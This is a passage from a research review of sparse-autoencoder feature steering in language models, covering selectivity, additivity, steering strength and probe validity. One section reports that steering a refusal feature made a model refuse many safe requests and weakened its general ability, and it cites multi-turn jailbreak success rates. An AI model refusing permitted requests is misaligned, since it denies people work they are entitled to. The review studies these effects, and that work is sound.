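The examples also show the limits of Pythia, the smaller model. Without steering, it continued "It has been found that" by repeating the same few words in a loop. Steering it towards positive sentiment produced a different loop, about "the most important part of the process". Probes can measure a shift in sentiment in such a model, but it is hard to say what the shift would mean to a reader.

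### Steering two features at once

One possible cause of the side effects is interaction between features, where the effect of one depends on how strongly another is active. Mueller and colleagues checked for this with the disjointness test on two targets, the science domain and positive sentiment. For each target, they paired its top feature with one for an unrelated concept.

The sums of the separate effects predicted the joint effects almost exactly. In the revised version, $R^2$ was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every combination of SAE, model and training correlation. Mueller and colleagues had expected additivity at low correlations and interaction between features trained on strongly correlated concepts, but they found no sign of interaction.

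Additive effects rule out interaction between the features as the explanation. For example, if the past-tense feature alone raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 1 and the sentiment feature alone raises them by 2, additive effects would total 3. The total would be more than 3 if the tense feature made the model more responsive to sentiment, and less than 3 if the two features competed for the same limited capacity. A total of 3 means that the tense feature adds the same unwanted 1 regardless of how strongly the sentiment feature is steered, so the side effect comes from the tense feature itself and how the rest of the model processes it.

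The result covers only interactions between the features that Mueller and colleagues clamped. Hundreds of other features may be active in an ordinary sentence, and the steered feature could interact with those. There is also reason to set aside the SSAE results, which were perfect in nearly every setting, because SSAEs are trained on the last layer and the probes that measure the effect are applied to that layer too. If the steering also took place there, no later layer stood between the edit and the linear probe, so the effects would add up almost by construction. For ReLU and Top-K SAEs, additivity is a real finding about the model, because they act on the middle layer and the remaining half of the network could have produced an interaction but didn't.

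### Choosing features by their effect on the output

The correlation used to pick the top features measures only how well they detect a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that steering improves two- to threefold after filtering out features with little effect on the output. Perhaps the features in the main experiment detected their concepts well but were poor at steering the output.

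Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a different choice of top feature, based on gradient attribution. They inserted the SAE into the model, so that a change in a feature's activation would pass through the later layers to a probe at the end. For each feature $i$ they then calculated

$$a_i = \frac{\partial\, \Pi(h^L)}{\partial f_i} \cdot f_i$$

where $\Pi(h^L)$ is the logit of the target concept's probe at the last layer $L$, and $f_i$ is the feature's activation. The derivative says how much the logit changes per unit of activation. Multiplying by the activation gives a rough estimate of how much the logit would fall if the feature were switched off. A feature with an activation of 4 and a derivative of 0.5, for instance, gets an attribution of 2. The top feature is the one with the highest average over the examples.

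At similar steering coefficients, the features for the four known concepts changed the log-odds far more than the features chosen by correlation. But their selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower. The effects of steering with two features at once were still additive.

Mueller and colleagues explain this by how gradient attribution selects features. It picks features with a large effect on the target's probe and does not penalise effects on the other probes, so it can pick a feature that affects every probe. The rerun therefore shows that stronger features are not necessarily selective. It does not show whether a search that also penalised side effects would have found better features.

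The first version of the paper, from December 2025, used gradient attribution for its main results, so it contains detailed scores for features chosen this way. The table gives each SAE's average, with the best single feature or concept in brackets. "Correlation" is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
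|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.31 (0.48) | 0.25 (1.16) | 0.21 (0.47) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.89) | 0.30 (0.50) | 0.25 (1.06) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.27 (0.74) | 0.29 (0.76) | 0.25 (1.21) | 0.21 (0.75) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.61) | 0.36 (1.00) | 0.32 (1.01) | 0.33 (0.76) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.33 (0.85) | 0.28 (0.76) | 0.30 (0.75) | 0.22 (0.29) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.62 (2.74) | 0.42 (1.41) | 0.25 (0.98) | 0.21 (0.51) |

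Most of the averages lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and the best features are often three or four times as selective as the average one. The most selective feature, from an SSAE on Pythia, scored 2.74, so its side effects added up to little more than a third of its effect on the target. In the SSAE trained on Gemma at a correlation of 0.1, no concept had an independence above 0.29, so the other concepts' features together moved each concept more than three times as much as its own did.

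The table also shows that the training correlation had little effect. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raised seven of the twelve averages, lowered three and left two unchanged. The largest change, for the SSAE on Pythia, was an improvement.

For Top-K on Pythia, average selectivity was 0.27 or 0.30 with gradient attribution, but as high as 0.84 with correlation in the revised version, a larger difference than "slightly lower" suggests. The comparison is rough because other details may have changed between the two versions. It still suggests that the choice of feature can matter a lot for some SAEs, although neither choice made side effects rare.

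### From the first version to the revision

The abstract of the first version described the features as "neither selective nor independent". In the revised paper, published at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Mueller and colleagues wrote more cautiously in the abstract that steering a feature "often affects many concepts", even in idealised settings. The new wording fits the scores better, because selectivity comes in degrees and a score of 2.74 is hard to reconcile with a feature having none.

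The change in method matters more than the change in wording because it makes the comparison between observation and intervention more direct. Mueller and colleagues now choose the features they steer mainly by correlation, as they do for the features behind the MCC, so they can show that the same feature that tracks one concept well disturbs others. Gradient attribution is now the check in an appendix. The additivity results are also slightly cleaner than in the first version, where $R^2$ was as low as 0.93 for the ReLU SAE on Gemma.

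Mueller and colleagues softened another conclusion. They first wrote that assuming one feature per concept "may often be insufficient". In the revision, they wrote that this assumption may often give suboptimal results, and added that the ranking of the SAEs hardly depends on how many features a probe may use.

### How far the experiment reaches

The sentences are grammatical English, but they are far more uniform than the text people normally train SAEs on. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this and the small number of concepts. All four concepts are also categorical, with two to four values each, so the experiment doesn't test concepts that vary continuously, such as how formal a text is. However, every sentence has a correct label for every concept, which made it possible to measure side effects. Mueller and colleagues say they aim to understand why and when steering fails, and they leave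 how often it fails in practice to larger benchmarks. A selectivity of 0.25 on these sentences is therefore not an estimate for steering in general.

Both models are small, and the largest SAEs in use elsewhere have millions of features. A larger SAE might find purer features, and a larger model might separate its concepts more cleanly. The experiment does not support the idea about model size, since Gemma has about thirty times as many parameters as Pythia and its features had more side effects. But two models from different families, with different SAEs, are too few to establish a trend.

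The SSAEs were trained on the last layer and the other SAEs were not, so an SSAE may look more selective than a Top-K SAE because of the layer rather than its training method. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this confound, but they kept the arrangement because the other SAEs tended to do worse on the last layer in pilot experiments. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs were trained on the same layer, and side effects were common with both.

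## Could the result come from the strength of steering or from the way effects are measured?

Mueller and colleagues published selectivity scores for only one steering strength, with each top feature set to five times its highest activation on their training sentences. They measured the effects with probes they had tested only on unsteered text. Either choice could have produced side effects that have little to do with the features themselves.

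### Steering at five times the maximum

Steering at five times a feature's maximum activation is not unusual, and Templeton and colleagues went up to ten times. But by definition, no training sentence activated the feature that strongly. The later layers learned to process the activations that text produces, and training did not determine how they should respond to others.

One way to check how far steering has moved an activation is to compare its direction and length before and after. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports this comparison for a Gemma 3 model. The cosine between the original and altered activations stayed above 0.99, and the altered ones were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. These differences are about as large as those between ordinary activations at the same position. Mueller and colleagues did not report comparable figures, so we don't know how far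 their steering went beyond the normal range.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal representations outside their usual range, and that this can be harmless or misleading depending on how the network responds to those representations.

If every effect grew in proportion to the coefficient, selectivity, the ratio of the target's change to the total off-target change, would stay the same. Stronger steering lowers selectivity only if the side effects grow by a larger factor than the intended effect. For example, suppose that at a coefficient of 2 the target's log-odds rise by 4 and the off-target changes add up to 3, a selectivity of 1.33. If the target's change then levels off at 5 while the side effects keep growing in proportion to the coefficient, they reach 7.5 at a coefficient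 of 5, and selectivity falls to 0.67.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the coefficient grows, while off-target concepts follow various patterns. The curve levels off partly because a probability can't exceed 1, a limit that log-odds don't have. He et al. steered two Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. Refusals of unsafe requests peaked at a coefficient of about 0.3 to 0.5 and fell almost to zero at larger ones. Refusals of safe requests, an unwanted side effect, also rose with the coefficient.

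*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also tested steering at five times the maximum activation, as Mueller and colleagues did, but it added the push instead of clamping the feature. At that strength, the breakdown rate was between 0.39 and 0.74, depending on the setting and on how the features were chosen.

A fixed multiple also steers some features more strongly than others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a feature whose decoder direction has many close neighbours with one that has few. The feature with many neighbours reached the same level of refusal at a much smaller coefficient. Some differences in selectivity between features may therefore come from differences in how strongly they were steered. Comparing features at coefficients that change each feature's own concept by the same amount would remove this problem.

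### What the additivity result can answer

Mueller and colleagues varied the strength in their test of disjointness, using coefficients of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and found that the effects were almost perfectly additive. If steering at 5 had made the model's responses saturated or chaotic, the effects of two such interventions would probably not have added up this closely. The result is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the strength explanation.

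The additivity result does not show that selectivity is the same at every strength, because additivity does not restrict how each feature's effect grows with the coefficient. A side effect could be zero up to a coefficient of 2 and grow quickly after that, and the two features would still pass the test. The high $R^2$ is also weak evidence about weak steering. If effects are roughly proportional to the coefficient, those at 0.1 are a fiftieth as large as those at 5, so errors in predicting them hardly affect an $R^2$ computed over the whole range.

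The obvious way to settle this is to calculate the selectivity scores again at a coefficient of 1 or less.

### A feature whose effect changes with strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength and direction of steering in three chat models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B). They looked for features behind the models' stock answers to questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?"

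One Qwen feature was most active on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so the researchers labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity and collected 96 answers at each steering coefficient. For scale, residual stream vectors at the feature's layer have an average length of about 1,577.

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
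|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers flagged as degenerate | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Variety of words, relative to no steering | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Turning up a disclaimer feature produced fewer disclaimers, the opposite of the expected effect. At +500, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, with lines such as "I am deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers soon started repeating phrases, so the new voice is only partly coherent on Qwen.

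In Gemma, steering a feature with a similar label at a coefficient of −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share using a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. This example is cleaner because the text was about as varied as without steering, and 89% of the answers had no signs of repetition.

A change like this is easy to confuse with a breakdown in the text. Another Qwen feature also seemed to lose its effect at +1000, but 89% of those answers were word loops or nonsense. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features for changes in the kind of effect. Only one passed their automatic test, and its text was repetitive junk. They do not estimate how common such changes are, because Qwen's text degrades at the strengths where a change could appear.

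The Gemma case matters most for selectivity. A selectivity score measured at one steering coefficient describes the feature only at that coefficient, and the model may respond quite differently at another, even if it remains fluent.

### Random directions of the same size

If any large enough change to a model's activations disturbed unrelated concepts, the side effects would be little evidence about SAE features in particular. The natural control is to steer with random vectors of the same size.

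Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder. When they lowered any one of them at −500, the model could still do ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe. When they lowered all three together, the model often kept a recipe's layout but filled it with invented codes. One tomato soup recipe listed its main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+".

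Adding three directions makes a bigger push than adding one, so the study compared the three-direction push with larger pushes along one feature and along 50 random directions. In each of these conditions, the steered vector was 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as the original and had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with it. The study also lowered five other sets of three features, all unrelated to introspection, with pushes of almost the same size.

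| Steering on Qwen | Placeholder text | Flagged as degenerate | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three introspection features, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five unrelated sets of three, −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3–54.2% | 0.30–1.17 |

The difference between 7 of 72 and 6 of 2,400 is large, but it concerns only one kind of damage. Measured by the ordinary count of degenerate text, the random directions did twice as much harm as the three features. The seven cases came from only three of the six prompts, and four came from the recipe prompt. On Qwen, then, the direction of a push determines what kind of damage it does.

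The other two models provide better evidence that features do more damage than random directions. On Gemma, raising three features together made 58% of answers to ordinary tasks degenerate, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. On Llama, lowering three features made 21% of answers degenerate, and lowering one feature at matched size made 12.5% degenerate. Random directions had no such effect on Llama. The Llama SAE is also the only one of the three trained on the chat model itself.

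These results count against the idea that size alone explains the side effects, since equally large pushes had clearly different consequences. But Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured damage to text, not shifts in labelled concepts, and Mueller and colleagues did not steer with random directions. We therefore can't tell how much a random push would change tense or sentiment in Mueller and colleagues' experiment. If random directions of equal length moved the eleven log-odds just as much, we could conclude little about SAEs from the low selectivity.

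The joint test can be consistent with additivity, even though three pushes that were harmless alone did damage together. Small additive shifts in a model's output scores can go unnoticed until their sum makes a different word the most likely. On Llama, lowering one feature with a push of matched size reduced the variety of words as much as lowering all three, so the size of the push explained most of the difference in variety.

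### Damage that the usual detectors miss

The "degenerate" figures come from a detector that uses the kind of rules standard in steering research. It flags an answer that is shorter than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. It misses text that keeps repeating the same phrases. When the Qwen disclaimer feature was steered at +500, the detector flagged none of the 96 answers, although only 12 were free of obvious repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

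A common alternative is to measure the probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that this wrongly favours repetitive text over coherent text in a changed voice, because repetition is easier to predict. They recommend also measuring the variety of words, although they have not checked their thresholds against human ratings.

Selectivity scores count a shift in sentiment or tense whether the steered model is still writing fluently or has started to repeat itself. Some of the measured side effects could therefore come from a general decline in the quality of the text. Measuring fluency at each steering coefficient would help separate these from the feature's specific effects.

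### Can the probes read steered activations?

Because the last-layer probes distinguished the concepts on unsteered sentences, Mueller and colleagues concluded that the side effects more likely come from the SAE features than from the probes. This is a reasonable first check, but a probe that is accurate on unsteered activations can still be wrong on steered ones.

Suppose two coordinates both track tense. The first is 1 for past and −1 for present, and the second is 0.1 for past and −0.1 for present. A probe with weights of 3 and 0.3 classifies every sentence correctly and relies almost entirely on the first coordinate, which adds 3 to the logit of a past-tense sentence, while the second adds 0.03. If steering towards positive sentiment then raises the second coordinate by 10, the past-tense logit rises by 3, as much as the first coordinate adds for a past-tense sentence, even if the model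 does not use the second coordinate for tense.

Two facts make it less likely that the side effects are only an artefact of this kind. First, the probes are applied to the last layer, from which the model calculates its next word, so most of what they measure has already passed through the later layers. Second, the same probes gave very different results for different SAEs. On Pythia, at a training correlation of 0.1, average selectivity was 0.29 for the ReLU SAE and 0.84 for the Top-K SAE. If the probes showed side effects everywhere, these scores would not differ so much. Still, a probe's errors could also show up more with one SAE than another if the two push in different directions.

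The choice of text can also affect the result. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the directions that work best for reading a concept with those that work best for steering it. In its main sentiment test, the probe used the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. One of the main sentiment results depended largely on this mismatch. Matching the texts also shortened the probe's text, so the test does not show whether the matching or the shortening changed the result.

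### Does a shift in a probe mean a change in the text?

A probe can report a change that never reaches the output. The simplest way to produce one is to steer with the probe's own weight vector. If $w$ is that vector, then

$$w \cdot (x + \alpha w) = w \cdot x + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

so the probe's logit rises at that layer whatever the rest of the model does. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) applied this kind of steering to hallucinations in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. At six strengths, it never turned a hallucinated answer into a correct one. The direction may merely accompany hallucination without causing it, or steering at one layer and one position may have been too crude. Correcting a fact is also a hard test, because the model may not know the right answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the general point that a model can contain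 a readable signal without using it to choose its output.

Other probe directions clearly change what a model writes. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) took a direction from a probe that predicts whether the next event in a story will be social, and used it to steer the model OLMo on 100 story openings. At a moderate strength, steering upwards raised the average score for social events by 17 percentage points, and steering downwards lowered it by 24. The scores for characters' inner lives and for the state of the world changed too. At twice that strength, steering upwards also left 7 of the 100 stories with no events. These side effects appeared in the text itself, although some may have occurred only because more social events leave less room for other kinds.

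In the four-concept experiment, the only evidence that the measured effects appear in written text is a few sample continuations, which are too few to confirm a matrix of 121 effects. Labelling a large sample of steered text for all four concepts would show whether readers can see the off-target shifts.

### Were the features well separated to begin with?

The steering result was surprising because the disentanglement scores had been high. If those scores overstated the disentanglement, the result is less surprising.

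Joshi and colleagues found with artificial codes that the disentanglement score rises when a code has many more entries than there are concepts, even if every entry is still a mixture of concepts. A plausible reason is that, with more entries available, the probe can find a few for each concept in which that concept happens to dominate, so its weights make the entries look less mixed than they are. Joshi and colleagues tested up to ten entries per concept, while the Top-K SAE for Pythia has over 400 features for each concept value. Its score is therefore probably too high, but nobody has measured by how much.

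Disentanglement is also measured as an average over thousands of features, but Mueller and colleagues steered with only eleven of them. Even if the average is correct, those eleven may not be disentangled.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is too low when concepts are spread over several entries, can also be too high by chance. If $m$ entries contain only noise, their correlations with a concept over $n$ examples have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the largest of them will be roughly

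$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

With 5,000 features and the 1,007 test sentences, that is about 0.13. The inflation can be much worse in small samples. In one test with half as many entries as examples, Joshi and colleagues got an MCC of 0.83 from pure noise. They advise caution when there is more than one entry for every ten examples.

This last problem should not affect the steering experiment, which chose its top features on the training sentences and scored them on separate ones. A feature that ranked highest only by chance in training would have a correlation near zero on the test sentences. The top features' MCCs were well below those of the probes, so it was already possible that these features tracked other concepts as well.

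So the steered features may already have been mixtures before steering. If so, steering exposed a flaw that the disentanglement score missed. The evidence is indirect, because the artificial codes were not learned by an SAE and represented continuous quantities rather than categories such as past and present. A direct test would correlate each steered feature with all eleven values, not only its own.

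### SAEs with random weights

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it has learned. They trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which part of the network stayed random:

- In a frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- In a frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's weights do.
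- In a soft-frozen SAE, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, which is adjacent to the layer that Mueller and colleagues steered. Probe accuracy is the accuracy of a probe that uses only one feature, and guessing would score 0.50. The last column is the Disentangle score from the RAVEL benchmark, which combines intended effects and side effects.

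| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their case is strong for detection, because the best single feature in an SAE with random decoder directions detected a concept almost as accurately as the best one in a trained SAE. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept, so a good correlation is weak evidence that a feature's decoder direction represents that concept.

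Trained SAEs have a larger advantage in editing than the headline result suggests. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is a small gain and the trained SAE's 0.72 is a much larger one. Across the models and layers tested, trained SAEs were significantly better at editing in 20 of 30 comparisons. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version, including the trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the benchmark could hardly distinguish them.

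Only the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one at layer 12, and its directions are not really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can still align a soft-frozen direction with a concept far more closely than chance would. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required cosine to 0.95, which reduces the possible overlap to about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68.

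RAVEL also uses a trained mask to change many features at once, so several imprecise directions can combine into a precise edit. Steering with a single top feature also adds any other concepts in that feature's decoder direction, with no other features to correct for them.

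## Do features behave the same way in other models and tasks?

Mueller and colleagues steered two small models on generated sentences. Other researchers have steered larger models on more ordinary tasks and also found side effects. But few of them measured several unrelated concepts at once, so most of their results can't be converted into a selectivity score.

### Social and political attitudes

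Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) came out five months after Golden Gate Claude and covered 29 features of the same model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the features related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied each feature's strength from −20 to 20 and ran the same tests at each setting. They used MMLU to measure general knowledge, PubMedQA for biomedical knowledge, and BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups, for nine kinds of bias, along with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

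None of the features lowered MMLU accuracy much at steering strengths between −5 and 5, a range Anthropic called the "sweet spot". Stronger steering in either direction lowered accuracy sharply. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) object in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that this test shows only that the model still works, because a feature with no effect would also leave accuracy intact. The criticism is fair, but several of Anthropic's features did have large effects within the range.

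Some of these effects were off-target. When the strength of a "gender bias awareness" feature rose from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigration changed that second share by only 3.9 points.

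The immigration feature may have been a poor choice for these questions. Durmus's *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) lists it as active on the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is much narrower than attitudes to immigration in general.

The appendix also compares steering with prompting, which helps explain the spillover. Instead of steering the model, the researchers told it to hold a certain view on one topic, then measured its answers on both topics. The table shows how far the answers moved, in percentage points. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the off-target change by the intended one.

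| What changed | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers | Off-target share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion feature, −5 to 5 | +50 | +21.6 | 0.43 |
| Abortion prompt, general support to general opposition | +70.2 | +35.2 | 0.50 |
| Abortion prompt, strong support to strong opposition | +55.0 | +7.6 | 0.14 |
| Immigration prompt, general support to caution | +22.3 | +47.6 | 0.47 |
| Immigration prompt, strong support to strong opposition | +12.3 | +48.8 | 0.25 |

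The feature was about as precise as the moderately worded prompts and less precise than the strongly worded ones. Prompting doesn't involve the SAE, so its spillover must come from the model itself, which probably learned to associate the two views from text whose writers often hold both. Part of the feature's side effect may have the same cause. This explanation fits Mueller and colleagues' results less well, because concepts such as tense and sentiment aren't as obviously linked.

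The "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance" features did better. Turning up either one tended to lower the bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the "multiple perspectives" feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without hurting accuracy on BBQ, while the "neutrality" feature slightly reduced it. Both features changed many things at once, as intended.

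The numbers are fairly noisy because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question. They also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed how it interpreted the question.

### General ability

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, refuse more harmful requests. They first asked it to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail and collected the features that were active when it refused. They then clamped candidate features to 12 on a sample of 250 requests and kept the one that raised refusals of harmful requests most consistently.

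The table compares clamping this feature to 10 or 12 with instructing the model in the system prompt to consider safety before answering. Wild Guard is a set of safe and harmful requests, many of them written to disguise what they are. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker uses several messages to try to persuade the model to comply.

| | Unsteered | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 | System prompt |
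|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (Wild Guard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Safe requests refused (Wild Guard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Successful multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

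The feature worked as intended, and it generalised from a single refusal about Molotov cocktails to many other kinds of harm. But at 12, the model also refused two-thirds of the safe Wild Guard requests and solved fewer than half as many maths problems as before.

Steering with a refusal feature unsurprisingly makes the model refuse more safe requests. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers. Accuracy also fell in every broad category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as mathematics. The steered model chose option C much more often than any other, so part of the MMLU loss may come from a bias towards that letter rather than a loss of knowledge. This bias can't explain the drop on GSM8K, whose problems have no lettered options.

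To check whether refusal is unusually tied to the model's other abilities, O'Brien and colleagues steered with a feature for Western philosophy, which they had found in the same Molotov refusal. It could reduce accuracy even more than the refusal feature did. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. When they clamped a refusal feature to 2.5 in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests rose from 60% to 80%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79% to 61%.

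The damage therefore occurs with more than one feature and in more than one model, but it may depend on the layer and strength of steering. O'Brien and colleagues chose the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini because their SAE had the lowest training loss there. Ronge and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B that steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic text, while the middle layers gave the best compromise between effect and control. O'Brien and colleagues didn't steer with random vectors of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from these particular features.

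The system prompt left the accuracy scores almost unchanged. It was slightly better than the feature against multi-turn attacks but much weaker on single harmful requests. It also made the model refuse more safe requests on XSTest, which includes some that only sound harmful, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The model refused 55% of the safe requests with the system prompt, 46% with the feature at 12, and 22% without any intervention.

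### Output language

Changing the language of an answer should not change its content, so language steering is a useful test for side effects. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, steered three models towards German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They ran 1,000 sentences in six languages through each model and looked for features that were more active in one language than in the others. They used this difference in activation as the steering coefficient, which kept the steering much closer to normal activity than using five times a feature's maximum would.

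In the first task, the prompt asked for a translation of an English sentence without naming the target language, so the steering had to determine it. Zwirner and colleagues compared steering with the features to naming the language in the prompt, and to an older method that sets the activations of individual neurons. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The averages over the five languages, calculated here from their results, are below.

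| Model | Prompt: right language | Prompt: BLEU | Feature: right language | Feature: BLEU | Neurons: right language | Neurons: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 30.9 | 96% | 9.1 | 5% | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 34.8 | 91% | 11.7 | 25% | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 30.7 | 91% | 14.8 | 45% | 11.2 |

Steering with a single feature produced the right language 92% of the time across all models and languages. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because Zwirner and colleagues picked the best feature for each language by its score on the same task.

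The BLEU scores for steering were less than half of those for prompting. The steered models mostly translated the sentence correctly, but the main side effect was that they then kept writing meaningless text, which lowered the score. Halving the steering strength didn't help, because both the share of text in the right language and the BLEU score dropped sharply.

The second task separates language from content more clearly. Llama 3.1 8B read a passage and a question in English and had to answer in another language. Zwirner and colleagues used 100 questions per language and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers were correct.

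| | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right language: steering | 38% | 80% | 82% |
| Answers in the right language: prompting | 36% | 29% | 20% |
| Answers in the right language: both | 84% | 95% | 96% |
| Correct among those: steering | 71% | 55% | 58% |
| Correct among those: prompting | 75% | 62% | 65% |
| Correct among those: both | 71% | 67% | 57% |

Steering changed the language more reliably than prompting did, and using both worked best. Among answers in the right language, steered ones were correct 4 to 7 percentage points less often than prompted ones. This gap is too small to mean much, since the prompted figure for Chinese comes from only about 20 answers. So steering the language features seems to have left most of the content intact.

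These three models were not trained to follow instructions, so prompting might work better in a model that was. Still, the result shows that a feature can be useful where a prompt alone often fails.

### Similar labels, different behaviour

The studies so far picked features for particular purposes and mostly report the ones that worked. Features looked up by their labels may work less often. Ronge and colleagues examined this with public SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 32,000 features.

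Steering reproduced the kind of success that Anthropic had reported. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita when it wasn't steered, but wrote about coffee when a coffee feature from layer 18 was turned up. More abstract features also worked, including one for grief and regret and one for hypothetical statements with "would have".

But layer 18 has five features whose labels mention coffee or cafés, with descriptions such as "references to coffee and its cultural significance" and "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to match each description and measured how strongly all five features responded. If the descriptions were accurate, each list should have got its strongest response from the feature it was written for, but only two of the five did. The feature described as "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded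 to "cup of poison" but not to the word "coffee" by itself.

Features with the same label can also differ. Three features in layers 6, 19 and 29 were all labeled "references to coffee", but they were active on different words and had different effects when used for steering. The one in layer 29 tracked the letters "coff". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", a side effect that someone trying to make a model talk less about coffee would be unlikely to expect.

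Steering with a feature sometimes failed to produce the concept it was meant to represent. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and the model didn't write about tennis until the coefficient reached 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee made the model mention coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird at every strength tested.

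In these cases, steering seems to have made a whole group of related concepts more likely, and the model then produced one of them. That would count as poor selectivity if measured. However, each example rests on one or a few prompts, and Ronge and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so the examples show how features can mislead but not how often this happens.

### Changing one fact about a city

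Researchers can measure side effects more systematically with the RAVEL benchmark because every entity in it has several known attributes. The benchmark copies feature values from one entity to another at the last token of the entity's name, using only entities and prompts for which the model already gives the right answers. If the chosen features represent only a city's country, copying them from Tokyo to Paris should change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan, but the model should still give French as the language and Europe as the continent.

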